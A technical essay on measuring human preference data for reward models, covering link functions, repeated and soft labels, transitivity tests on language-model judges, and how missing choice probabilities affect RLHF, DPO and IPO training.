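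The two kinds of improvement can differ greatly in size. In the 0.9/0.5 example, learning to distinguish the two kinds of prompt lowers the log-loss by 0.102. In the earlier example with Gaussian noise and a single feature *z*, suppose that equal numbers of pairs compare *z* = 1, 2 and 3 with the reference, and that both models must use a multiple of *z* as the reward. Replacing the logistic link with the correct Gaussian one then lowers the loss by only about 0.001. Xing estimated a similar misfit in Chatbot Arena votes, about 0.0009 in the units used here.

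A logistic model with a more flexible function of *z* as the reward could remove even that 0.001. A fair comparison would therefore vary the link and the reward class separately.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) makes a larger change to the model. Its General Preference Model can represent cyclic preferences because it gives each response several numbers instead of a single score. On data with such cycles, it predicted almost every choice correctly and did much better than a Bradley–Terry model. This shows that the model can learn cycles when they exist, but not how common they are in ordinary preference data.

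When each response appears in only one pair, the data contain no cycles, so a general model's advantage must come from how it learns and generalizes. For example, a network that processes both responses together may detect that they give different answers to a sum, while one that scores them separately may not.

Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry formulas "a useful approximation" that often works well in RLHF. Low held-out loss relative to other models can support that practical claim even if the noise is not logistic.

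To look for a violation, a developer could take a general model that predicts well and check whether its predicted log-odds sum to zero around loops of responses to the same prompt. But when the training data contain few loops, those predictions are extrapolations, and people would have to compare the responses in each loop to confirm them.

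## What repeated labels and other measurements reveal

Single labels don't show how often two people would disagree about the same pair of responses. Asking a second person about each pair does, and asking more people gives more detail about that disagreement.

### What each extra label adds

Suppose language models A and B answer the same prompts, and *k* independent annotators judge each pair of answers. If *p* is the probability that an annotator prefers A's answer in a given pair, the chance that all *k* prefer it is the average of *p*^*k* over pairs. So *k* labels per pair reveal the first *k* moments of the distribution of *p* (the averages of *p*, *p*², …, *p*^*k*).

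Two labels are enough to separate disagreement within pairs from differences between pairs. If A wins 70% of the labels and two annotators disagree about 30% of the pairs, the average of 2*p*(1 − *p*) is 0.30, so the average of *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.15. The variance of a single label is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the rest of it must come from differences between pairs:

$$\mathrm{Var}(p)=0.21-0.15=0.06$$

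Choice probabilities then have a standard deviation of about 0.24. This rules out the two extremes that single labels allowed, a 70/30 split on every pair and unanimity on every pair, but very different distributions still fit the data.

| | People all prefer A on 40% of pairs and split evenly on the rest | People all prefer B on 11% of pairs and split 79/21 for A on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator chooses A | 70% | 70% |
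| Two annotators disagree | 30% | 30% |
| Three annotators all choose A | 47.5% | 43.2% |
| Three annotators all choose B | 7.5% | 11.8% |
| Highest possible accuracy | 70% | 81% |
| Noise floor (log-loss) | 0.416 | 0.463 |

A third label distinguishes these populations. All three annotators agree on 55% of pairs in both populations, but the populations differ in how often they agree on each response. If the two responses appear in random order, this difference disappears because the distribution of *p* becomes symmetric around one half. Its third moment then follows from its second, and only a fourth label would add a new moment.

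Two labels per pair also narrow the range of possible values for the noise floor. With single labels, the floor in this example could be anywhere from 0 to 0.611. With two labels and a disagreement rate of 30%, it is between 0.416 and 0.477. For a given disagreement rate, the floor is lowest when people are either unanimous or evenly split on each pair, and highest when every pair is equally contested. For squared error, two labels determine the floor exactly, at 0.15.

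Estimating one pair's choice probability *p* takes far more labels per pair than estimating the overall disagreement rate. With *k* labels, the standard error of the pair's win rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*), so at *p* = 0.7 it is 0.23 with four labels and 0.046 with 100. Two labels on each of 10,000 pairs would give the overall disagreement rate with a standard error of about half a percentage point.

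Four annotators judging a pair with *p* = 0.7 will all choose A 24% of the time, split evenly 26% of the time and favor B 8% of the time. The resulting soft labels (the fraction of annotators who preferred the first response) therefore vary more than the choice probabilities do. In the example above, their variance would be 0.06 + 0.15/4, or about 0.098, instead of 0.06.

### Datasets with several labels per pair

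| Dataset | Pairs | Judges per pair | Average share in the majority | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 10,461 (9,413 in the soft-label version) | two crowdworkers and two experts | 63% | Jha; Halpern and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2 | about 21,000 | three to five people, who rate each response | 74% | Halpern and colleagues |
| HelpSteer3 | about 20,000 after filtering | several people | – | Fang and colleagues |
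| OpenAI summaries with repeated labels | 3,217 | 7.56 people on average | 84% | Halpern and colleagues |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | ten reward models, no people | 76% | Halpern and colleagues |

The majority shares overstate agreement because chance alone produces majorities. Even if people split evenly on every pair, three annotators would put an average of 75% of their labels on the majority side, four would put 69% and seven would put 66%. HelpSteer2's 74% is therefore close to what chance would produce, while the 84% for summaries shows real agreement. MultiPref's 63% is lower than four independent two-way labels should produce, perhaps because of how the calculation handled ties. The rate at which two annotators disagree avoids this problem because its expected value does not depend on how many people labeled each pair.

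For MultiPref, Jha found that the two experts gave different answers on 50.1% of pairs, although the dataset's creators had assumed no variability within each group of annotators. Annotators could call a tie, which probably accounts for many of the disagreements, so one can't convert the 50.1% directly into an average of *p*(1 − *p*). Without the tie option, this rate would mean that experts split evenly on almost every pair.

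Jha also compared the two groups on the 2,885 pairs where both experts agreed and both crowdworkers agreed. The groups named opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs, but that rate alone does not show that experts and crowdworkers have different preferences. If both groups had the same choice probability of 0.82 on every pair and nobody called a tie, they would still name opposite winners on about 9% of such pairs.

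A better test uses all four labels. Write *e*₁ and *e*₂ for the experts' labels and *c*₁ and *c*₂ for the crowdworkers', with 1 for the first response and 0 for the second. If the labels are independent, then for each pair

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(e_1-c_1)(e_2-c_2)\big]=(p_{\text{expert}}-p_{\text{crowd}})^2$$

Averaging this product over pairs would measure how far apart the two groups' choice probabilities are. The average would be about zero if the two groups had the same probabilities, however much people disagreed within each group.

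Averages over many pairs depend less on who labels them. Jha ranked MultiPref's six language models using each group's labels and got the same order both times. But switching groups changed the models' win rates enough that ten models spread over the same range would have an 86% chance of at least one change in order.

Jha reported in August 2026 that few preference datasets keep each annotator's label. Jha examined only four, two of which could not support a comparison of annotator groups, but Halpern and colleagues and Fang and colleagues also relied on short lists of datasets. Both lists included MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and PersonalLLM. Jha says HelpSteer2 contains only combined scores for each response, while Halpern and colleagues built soft labels from individual helpfulness ratings. They may have used different releases.

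A large dataset may not contain repeated labels. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million preferences between answers to 300,000 questions. Most are inferred from votes on online forums. A later comment counts as preferred to an earlier one if its vote score is higher. Many people may have voted, but the dataset records only one preference per pair. Like pairs derived from PRISM's ratings, these preferences cannot form a cycle.

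### Training on soft labels

With soft labels, a developer can train a reward model on the share of annotators who preferred each response. If three of four annotators prefer a response, the log-loss for that pair is lowest at a score gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. Training on the majority's choice alone would keep widening the gap.

Fang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on MultiPref using either soft labels or majority labels. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the soft-label model had an average squared error of 0.236, compared with 0.295 for the majority-label model. On RewardBench, the soft-label model had the larger error, 0.209 compared with 0.194. Soft labels may be less useful on RewardBench because its labels mostly mark which response is correct.

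Halpern and colleagues used soft labels to train the pairwise-calibrated ensembles described earlier, in which the share of reward functions favoring a response should match the share of people who prefer it. Their method has three steps:

1. Train one reward model to match the soft labels as closely as possible, measured by squared error.
2. For each pair, subtract the ensemble's current vote share from the soft label, and train another reward model on what is left.
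3. Choose new weights for all the reward models to minimize the squared error, then return to step 2.

They trained eight reward models on each of four datasets. Ensembles of two to four models already had a lower error than any single reward function could achieve by voting for one response in every pair, and gains tapered off at around six models. At *p* = 0.7, for example, a single vote has a squared error of at least 0.09. But a single Bradley–Terry model can also predict 70%, and then its error would be zero. The comparison therefore does not show that an ensemble predicts choice probabilities better than one Bradley–Terry model.

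The ensemble needs no link function because its choice probabilities are the shares of reward functions that score each response higher. It can also represent some cycles, which a Bradley–Terry model cannot, because different reward functions can rank the responses differently. But each function's ranking can satisfy at most two of the preferences A over B, B over C and C over A, so the three choice probabilities can add up to at most 2. If people made each of these choices 90% of the time, the probabilities would add up to 2.7, and no ensemble could match them.

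Soft labels are noisy, so even a perfect ensemble appears to have some error. Halpern and colleagues show that with *n* annotators per pair, the measured squared error exceeds the true one by the average of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With an average *p*(1 − *p*) of 0.15 and four annotators, the excess is about 0.04. They treat this excess as an unknown constant, which does not affect which ensemble is best. But with at least two labels per pair, one can estimate and subtract it. If *f* is a pair's soft label, *f*(1 − *f*)/(*n* − 1) is an unbiased estimate of that pair's *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, but it is undefined when there is only one label.

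### Repeating every comparison with language models

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (September 2026) repeated every comparison among a fixed set of items, but mostly with language models as subjects. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks: choosing the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the larger of two US cities, or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, which form 1,225 pairs. Every model judged every pair under four wordings of the instructions and in both orders, and was sampled repeatedly in each of these eight conditions.

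They then tested strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, this condition requires A's win rate against C to be at least as high as the larger of those two rates. Every model that converts score differences into choice probabilities through a single increasing function satisfies the condition, so a violation is evidence against both the logistic and Gaussian links.

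The test has four steps:

1. Rank the items by their average win rate.
2. For every three items in that order, measure how far the win rate of the top item over the bottom one falls short of the requirement, and average these shortfalls.
3. Fit an increasing curve that predicts each pair's win rate from the difference between the two items' average win rates.
4. Simulate 1,000 datasets from that curve and check how often their average shortfall is as large as the observed one.

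The test rejected strong stochastic transitivity in nearly all combinations of model and task. Pooling different instructions or orders could have caused these rejections, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each condition. Every reported result was still significant at the 5% level. The median excess over the simulated shortfall ranged from 0.0002 to 0.092 across models and tasks. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

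The simulated data are approximate because they use average win rates in place of the unknown scores. This could matter for the smallest excesses but is unlikely to explain the largest.

A violation also does not prove that a subject has more than one ordering. Suppose judgments have Gaussian noise, and A, B and C have mean scores of 2, 1 and 0. If the standard deviation is 3 for A and 0.5 for the others, A beats B 63% of the time, B beats C 92% of the time, and A beats C only 74% of the time. This violates the condition, even though the mean scores put the items in a single order. The cycle involving the athlete is stronger evidence, because no single order of the three people agrees with the majority choice on every pair.

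Chawla and colleagues propose that each model mixes several consistent orderings. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with some chance of answering at random. In the fit for DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, some orderings ranked Denver third in population, while the most common one ranked it 41st. In most cases, the mixture predicted win rates on pairs left out of the fitting at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model did.

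Mixtures do not explain every violation. For Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas, the fit put all the weight on one ordering, yet the transitivity test rejected a single score in every condition. Something else, such as noise that differs between items, must have caused these violations.

The only human data in the reported results are votes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about the same car dilemmas. The mixture divided them into three orderings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The reported transitivity tests cover only the language models, so they do not show how often people violate the condition.

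Resampling an AI judge measures the judge's choice probabilities, not those of the people whose preferences it is supposed to predict. The judge's probabilities depend partly on the sampling temperature, which controls how random its output is. If a judge answers with a single token, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds and turns a 70% choice probability into 84.5%. In tests by Jha, one judge agreed with its own earlier answers on just 47.2% of items when only the output format was changed. Reversing the order of the responses changed which one was preferred on 24–45% of items for three judges. A thousand samples from a judge can therefore give a precise probability that applies to only one set of instructions.

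### Response times, ratings and anchors

Developers could ask each annotator for more information instead of asking more annotators. They would then have to assume how each kind of information relates to people's preferences.

**Response times.** People often decide faster when they have a stronger preference. *ResponseRank* ranks each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger score gaps. It ranks annotators' comparisons separately because some people are slower than others. The method assumes only that, for a given annotator, faster choices reflect stronger preferences.

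In simulations where this held at least approximately, the method needed 61–83% as much data as ordinary Bradley–Terry training to reach the same performance. On MultiPref, response times did not help. Annotators also had to rate the responses and justify their choices, which may have obscured any link between how quickly they chose and how strong their preference was.

Annotators can also rate how much better one response is than the other. On MultiPref, using these ratings in *ResponseRank* raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

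*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) treats such ratings as fractional labels, with "slightly better" counting as 0.75. It assumes that the average rating of a pair equals its choice probability. Under this assumption, ratings give the same expected loss as yes-or-no labels but less random error. The assumption would fail if annotators reported the strength of their own preference. For example, if 70% of people find A slightly better and 30% find B slightly better, the probability of choosing A is 0.70, but the average rating is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.60.

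Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. Annotators would then have to predict other people's choices as well as make their own. A developer could check these predictions by asking a second person to choose between the responses in each pair. If the predictions are accurate, the second person should choose the "slightly better" response in 75% of the pairs with that label.

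**Anchor labels.** An anchor label records whether a response is better than a fixed standard. Fang and colleagues use a low standard τ₁ and a high standard τ₂ to separate the mean *r* of people's judgments of a response from their standard deviation *s*, which pairwise labels cannot do. If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the probabilities of passing each standard, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the corresponding points on the standard normal curve, then

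$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1$$

Suppose the standards are 0 and 2. If 84% of people say a response passes the low standard and 16% say it passes the high one, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

This calculation assumes that judgments are Gaussian and that everyone applies the same standards to every prompt. A third standard would test the Gaussian assumption, because two unknowns would then have to fit three probabilities. The method still needs repeated labels or a network that combines labels from different responses, because one anchor label cannot reveal *q*₁, just as one preference label cannot reveal *p*.

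In their experiments, Fang and colleagues used other reward models and AI judges to create the anchor labels. For models trained on MultiPref, these labels raised RewardBench accuracy from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. The anchors added information about quality from stronger models, so the higher accuracy does not show that the estimated standard deviations match how much people disagree.

Agreement among annotators was the only signal that clearly helped *ResponseRank* on MultiPref. It raised RewardBench 2 accuracy by 3.0 percentage points, but measuring it requires the repeated labels that the other signals were supposed to replace.

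### A design that could test the link function

Testing the link requires loops, because without them the scores can adjust to fit any choice probabilities. One possible design uses 50 prompts with five responses each. The ten pairs of responses to each prompt form six independent loops, and 25 annotators judge each pair. This takes 50 × 10 × 25 = 12,500 labels.

The responses should range from clearly good to clearly bad. Suppose five responses are evenly spaced in quality, so that each beats the next 70% of the time. The best response then beats the worst 98.2% of the time under the Gaussian link and 96.7% of the time under the logistic link. If the Gaussian link is correct, comparing the best logistic fit with the best Gaussian fit across all 50 prompts would detect the difference a little more than 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the score gaps were half as large, the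 same test would need roughly twenty times as many labels.

The test assumes only that the link has the same shape everywhere. Each response gets its own score, so the result does not depend on how a neural network generalizes. The amount of noise in people's judgments can also differ between prompts, because changing it only rescales the scores within a prompt.

Each annotator should judge at most one pair per prompt, since someone who compares all five responses may try to keep their answers consistent. For each pair, half the annotators should see the responses in reverse order. The researchers should also record who gave each label and ask some annotators to judge the same pairs again after a delay. If the logistic link does not fit the data, these repeated labels can help show whether lasting differences between annotators are the cause.

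Careless answers could make a wrong link function appear to fit the data. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes an annotator who sometimes answers at random and otherwise chooses according to the true choice probability. Suppose the noise in the non-random choices is Gaussian, and in those choices A beats B and B beats C 70% of the time. If one answer in ten is random, both rates fall to 68%, and A beats C 81.8% of the time. Given the 68% rates, the logistic link predicts 81.9%, so a test with only these three responses would almost certainly fail to detect that the link is wrong.

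Golden questions, which have known answers, can show how often annotators are careless. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend questions that look like the rest of the task and have highly certain answers. If annotators answered one question in ten at random, they would get about 5% of such questions wrong.

Similarly structured data already exist for jokes. The joke task used by Chawla and colleagues came from a collection of 4,030 jokes, in which each joke was compared with 14 others and five people judged every pair. The collection contains 28,210 pairs and more than 24,000 independent loops. Jokes are easier to connect this way than responses because people can compare any two jokes.

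### The same budget spent on new prompts

For training a reward model, new pairs are usually a better use of money. Suppose a developer buys *B* labels and collects *k* for each pair. The variance of an estimated average win rate is

$$\frac{k\,\mathrm{Var}(p)+\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{B}$$

With the earlier values of 0.06 and 0.15, the variance is 0.21/*B* for one label per pair, 0.27/*B* for two and 0.39/*B* for four. Four labels per pair nearly double the variance for the same budget. With 25 labels per pair, the 12,500 labels in the proposed design would estimate an average win rate about as precisely as single labels on 1,600 different pairs. They would also cover only 50 prompts, far too few to train a reward model on the range of questions users ask.

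The results from *ResponseRank* do not overturn this. Using annotator agreement, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry training with about 30% fewer pairs, or 70 instead of 100. But every pair had four labels, so those 70 pairs required 280 labels, which a developer could have used to label 280 different pairs once each.

Measuring a reward model's errors requires far fewer repeats. With a budget of 100,000 labels, a developer could label 95,000 pairs and ask a second annotator about 5,000 of them, chosen at random. If the second annotator disagreed on 30% of those pairs, the developer would know the overall disagreement rate to within about 1.3 percentage points. If those pairs were held out from training, the developer could also use their labels to detect a typical error of about 8 percentage points in the model's predicted probabilities.

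The design for testing the link needs more labels, but 12,500 is only about a tenth of the number in Anthropic's helpfulness data. Developers would not have to repeat the test for every reward model, because it examines how people choose. They could use the result until the kind of prompt or the annotator population changed substantially.

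## When the missing probabilities change the trained model

A developer could skip these measurements if the missing choice probabilities didn't affect the trained language model, and Sun and colleagues argue that they often don't. Developers use a reward model to pick out good responses, so it only has to rank responses correctly, and the size of the score gaps doesn't matter.

### Getting the order right

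Sun and colleagues call this requirement order consistency. A learned reward function meets it if, for any two responses, it gives the higher score to the one with the higher true reward. Such a function could give scores of 1, 2 and 50 to responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The predicted choice probabilities would then be badly wrong. But best-of-N sampling, which generates several responses and shows the one with the highest score, would show the same response with either set of scores.

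If only the order of the responses matters, developers don't need the Bradley–Terry model to learn it. Sun and colleagues propose splitting each pair and training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, given only that response and its prompt. The classifier's predicted log-odds of winning then serve as the score. Developers can therefore use standard methods such as decision trees, which do not fit easily into a model built on score differences.

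Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and responses from six language models. An existing reward model supplied the "true" scores, and simulated annotators chose between responses, making fewer errors when the gap between the true scores was larger. The researchers then used each trained reward model to pick the best of 500 responses and checked that response's true score.

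The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry models at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 labels, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The simulated annotators followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, apart from a scale factor, so the classifiers' advantage must come from how they learn from noisy labels, and the runs do not show what happens when the formula is wrong. They also cannot show whether the gaps between scores matter, because best-of-500 sampling uses only the order of the scores.

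Sun and colleagues also simulated comparisons between responses to different prompts. Training on these comparisons produced better reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. Such comparisons would also connect the separate parts of the comparison graph, but it is unclear how consistently people could compare, for example, a recipe with a poem.

### One label does not reveal the order

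Learning which response more people prefer is easier than learning choice probabilities, but a single label is not enough for that either. If 70% of people prefer response A, three labels in ten will favor B. A majority vote of three annotators would still pick B 22% of the time.

A reward model can often recover the majority's choice by combining labels from similar pairs. This fails when the majority's choice differs between pairs that the model cannot distinguish. If A wins 70% of the labels in a group of indistinguishable pairs, with one label per pair, always ranking A first could match the majority on every prompt or contradict it on 30% of them.

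Sun and colleagues prove that a model that agrees with noisy labels will also tend to agree with the true order, but their Proposition 9 applies only if the model agrees with more than 85% of new labels. To guarantee that the model orders at least half of all pairs correctly, agreement must exceed 98.4%. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If their labels were independent, no model could have matched a new contractor's label more than about 84% of the time. The proposition therefore guarantees nothing for data like these, although a reward model trained on them may still order most pairs correctly.

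### Where the size of the gap matters

Most reinforcement learning from human feedback does not simply pick the highest-scoring response. Developers train the language model to earn high scores while penalizing it for moving away from the model they started with. For each prompt, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where π gives the trained model's probability of writing each response, π₀ gives the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, include a short proof of the solution. Dividing the objective by β and rearranging turns it into a constant minus the divergence between π and

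$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*. For two responses, *Z*(*x*) cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\times e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

Training thus multiplies the odds of one response over another by a factor that grows exponentially with the gap between their scores. The table uses β = 0.5 and assumes the starting model writes only A or B, each half the time.

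| People choose A | Score gap | Odds of A multiplied by | A's share after penalized training | A's share with best-of-four sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 2.25 | 69.2% | 93.8% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 5.4 | 84.5% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 81 | 98.8% | 93.8% |

If people prefer A to B, best-of-four sampling shows A unless all four samples are B, however strong the preference is, whereas the result of penalized training depends on that strength. Kallus also notes that rewards that rank every pair of responses correctly can still lead to different policies (a policy, written π here, is the language model's rule for choosing responses).

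A well-calibrated reward model can therefore train the wrong policy. Suppose again that people prefer A 90% of the time on cooking prompts and 50% of the time on legal ones, while the reward model predicts 70% for both. Training would then produce a policy that chooses A 84.5% of the time on every prompt. With the right probabilities, the policy would choose A 98.8% of the time on cooking prompts and stay at 50% on legal ones. The policy trained on the 70% predictions moves away from its starting point on legal prompts, where the change gains people nothing on average, and doesn't move far enough on cooking prompts.

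Adjusting β cannot correct this, because the same β applies to both subjects. Adjusting β can correct an error that multiplies every score gap by the same number, which makes the choice between logistic and Gaussian links less important. Suppose the developer sets β separately for each link so that a 70% preference multiplies the odds by 5.4. A 90% preference then multiplies them by 81 under the logistic link and by about 63 under the Gaussian. A 99% preference multiplies them by about 9,800 under the logistic link and 1,800 under the Gaussian. If A and B start out equally likely, A ends up with more than 98% of their combined probability in all four cases. The difference between the links matters more when the preferred response starts out rare.

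Even exact choice probabilities may not determine the right factor by which to multiply the odds. In the earlier examples of mixed populations that choose A 70% of the time, the average score gap ranged from 0.85 to 2.12, so a policy that maximized average reward would multiply the odds by between 5.4 and about 69, depending on the population.

When the penalty is very weak, the order of the scores again determines what the model writes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the extreme case with no penalty, in which the model always writes the highest-scoring response and ignores minority preferences.

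### Overfitting in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does away with the separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for π* to express the score gap through the language model's own probabilities:

$$r_A-r_B=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(A)\,\pi_0(B)}{\pi(B)\,\pi_0(A)}$$

Developers put this gap into the Bradley–Terry log-loss and train the language model directly on the preference labels.

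Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that when every label of a pair favors A, the best-fitting gap is infinite. Dividing it by β leaves it infinite, so the penalty cannot stop the model from driving B's probability to zero. Labels can be unanimous even when the true preference is far from it. This is always the case when a pair has only one label, and if people prefer A 80% of the time, three labels will all agree 52% of the time.

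Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that minimizing the DPO loss pushes the gap between the two responses in every pair toward infinity, for any positive β. The proof assumes that each pair has one label, no response appears in more than one pair, and every response has its own adjustable parameter. A larger β slows the gap's growth but does not change its limit.

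The loss also does not determine where the lost probability goes. It reaches its minimum whenever the rejected responses have zero probability and the chosen ones have any probability above zero. A model could therefore minimize the loss while almost never writing the responses people chose and putting nearly all its probability on text no annotator saw.

Real language models do not have a separate parameter for each response. If the network treats similar pairs alike, conflicting labels on those pairs can keep the gap finite, just as repeated labels of one pair would. Fisch and colleagues reply that language models have billions of parameters, far more than there are labels, so the example is closer to practice than it looks. How far the gap grows then depends on how long training runs and how the network generalizes.

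Reward models have the same infinite target, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that developers ordinarily avoid the worst outcome by regularizing them. Regularization keeps the scores finite, so the penalty can still affect the trained model. It doesn't recover the missing probability, because the size of the gap between scores depends partly on the developer's training choices.

### A finite target for each label

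Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO). Instead of rewarding log-odds, which have no upper limit, it rewards the probability that people prefer the model's response to one drawn from the data. The penalty for leaving the starting model stays the same. For each labeled pair, the loss is proportional to

$$\left(\ln\frac{\pi(\text{chosen})\,\pi_0(\text{rejected})}{\pi(\text{rejected})\,\pi_0(\text{chosen})}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

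so a label pulls the change in log-odds toward 1/(2β) and no further. With two equally likely responses and β = 0.5, the two methods multiply the odds of A as follows.

| Information about the pair | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| People choose A 70% of the time | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| People choose A 90% of the time | 81 | 2.2 |
| People always choose A | no limit | 2.7 |
| One label for A, with no other data | no limit | 2.7 |

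IPO does not need the Bradley–Terry assumption, but it still treats a single label as if everyone agreed with it. A pair on which people split 55/45 gets the same target as one on which they split 99/1, unless the network combines the pair's label with labels from other pairs. IPO does limit the damage caused by not knowing the choice probability.

The original experiments used only three or four possible responses. DPO put all its probability on a response that won every comparison, however strong the penalty, while IPO stayed near the starting policy when the penalty was strong. The researchers left tests on language models to future work.

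Later results with language models are less favorable to IPO. According to *ConfPO* (2025), many variants of DPO, including IPO, have not shown a consistent advantage over the original. Fisch and colleagues also found that IPO can weaken a preference when given more evidence for it. If labels favor C over B and B over A, IPO sets the gap between C and A to twice its target for one pair. Adding a label for C over A shrinks that gap to four-thirds of the target, because the loss for the new label is lowest when the gap equals the target.

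Fisch and colleagues prefer to bring back the reward model. They train one on the labels, then train the language model to match its score gaps, which are always finite. To test this, they relabeled pairs of summaries using another reward model as the truth, and selected 30,000 pairs in which longer summaries won more or less often than usual. When shorter summaries won at least half the time, even though the true reward model generally scored longer summaries higher, every version of their method that copied a reward model beat both DPO and IPO.

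The gain was small on Anthropic's helpfulness data when no bias was added. An AI judge preferred responses from the developers' best version to DPO's in 49.7% of comparisons and preferred DPO's in 46.9%. The difference would probably have been larger if infinite gaps had badly damaged the DPO model. The developers had also chosen the training settings using held-out data, which may have stopped the gaps from growing too far.

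Another approach is to make smaller updates on uncertain pairs. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) suggests this because DPO weights every pair equally, even though some preferences are much stronger than others. But this approach needs an uncertainty score for each pair, which a single label cannot provide.

### Learning a policy without a link function

Kallus still assumes that choices depend on a score gap but does not assume a formula for the link. The goal is the policy with the highest average reward among those that stay, on average, within a fixed distance of the starting model. Under this limit, multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the best policy, so the method does not need to estimate the scale of the rewards.

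Each candidate policy changes the log-odds between the two responses in a pair. The formula for π* shows that the best policy's change is proportional to the true reward gap, so the probability that people choose the first response must be an increasing function of that change. The method looks for a policy whose log-odds changes explain the labels in this way, and learns the function from the same data. One label per pair is enough because pairs with similar changes should have similar win rates, even if their prompts are otherwise unrelated.

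Kallus develops three versions:

- **Profiled.** For each candidate policy, fit the increasing curve that makes the labels most probable, then choose the policy with the best fit.
- **Orthogonalized.** Estimate the win rate at each value of the implied number by averaging over nearby pairs, and use that estimate in the log-loss. Small errors in the estimated curve then have little effect on the policy.
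- **Ranking.** Compare pairs with each other, and favor policies that give higher numbers to pairs the first response won than to pairs it lost.

All three versions have proofs that the learned policy approaches the best one as labels accumulate, but the profiled version has no guaranteed rate. For one fairly rich class of policies, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the error bound shrinks as *n*^(−1/4) for the orthogonalized version and *n*^(−1/12) for the ranking version, where *n* is the number of labels. Halving the bound would take 16 times as many labels with the orthogonalized version and 4,096 times as many with the ranking version.

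These guarantees replace the assumption about the link with assumptions about the policy. The main one is realizability, which means the language model must be able to represent the best policy. If it can't, each version may produce a different policy, and Kallus warns that one of them could fit the preferences well but earn less reward. The theorems don't cover this case. A developer also can't check realizability from the labels alone, because the best policy depends on the unknown rewards.

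The labeled pairs must also cover the responses the starting model might write, and the earlier conditions for identifying the score gaps up to a common scale must hold.

In the main simulation, each run had 1,000 labeled pairs and ten possible responses per prompt. The link was an average of two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions, as if half the annotators leaned toward the first response and half toward the second. With no shift, the link was logistic and all the methods did well. At the largest shift, a reward gap of 1 gave a choice probability of only 56%, while a gap of 2 gave 94%. DPO did worse as the shift grew. The orthogonalized version did best at every shift, and the profiled version did somewhat worse than that but stayed steady.

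Kallus then trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, using another reward model's scores as the true scores. DPO again did worse as the link moved away from the logistic curve. The ranking version was the most stable of the three, but it used a smoother loss than the one in the theorem, so the guarantee does not apply to it directly. Kallus did only four runs and advises reading the results qualitatively.

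Simulated annotators made all the choices in both experiments, using link functions that were sometimes far from logistic. A developer's gain on human labels would depend on how far people's choices depart from the logistic curve.
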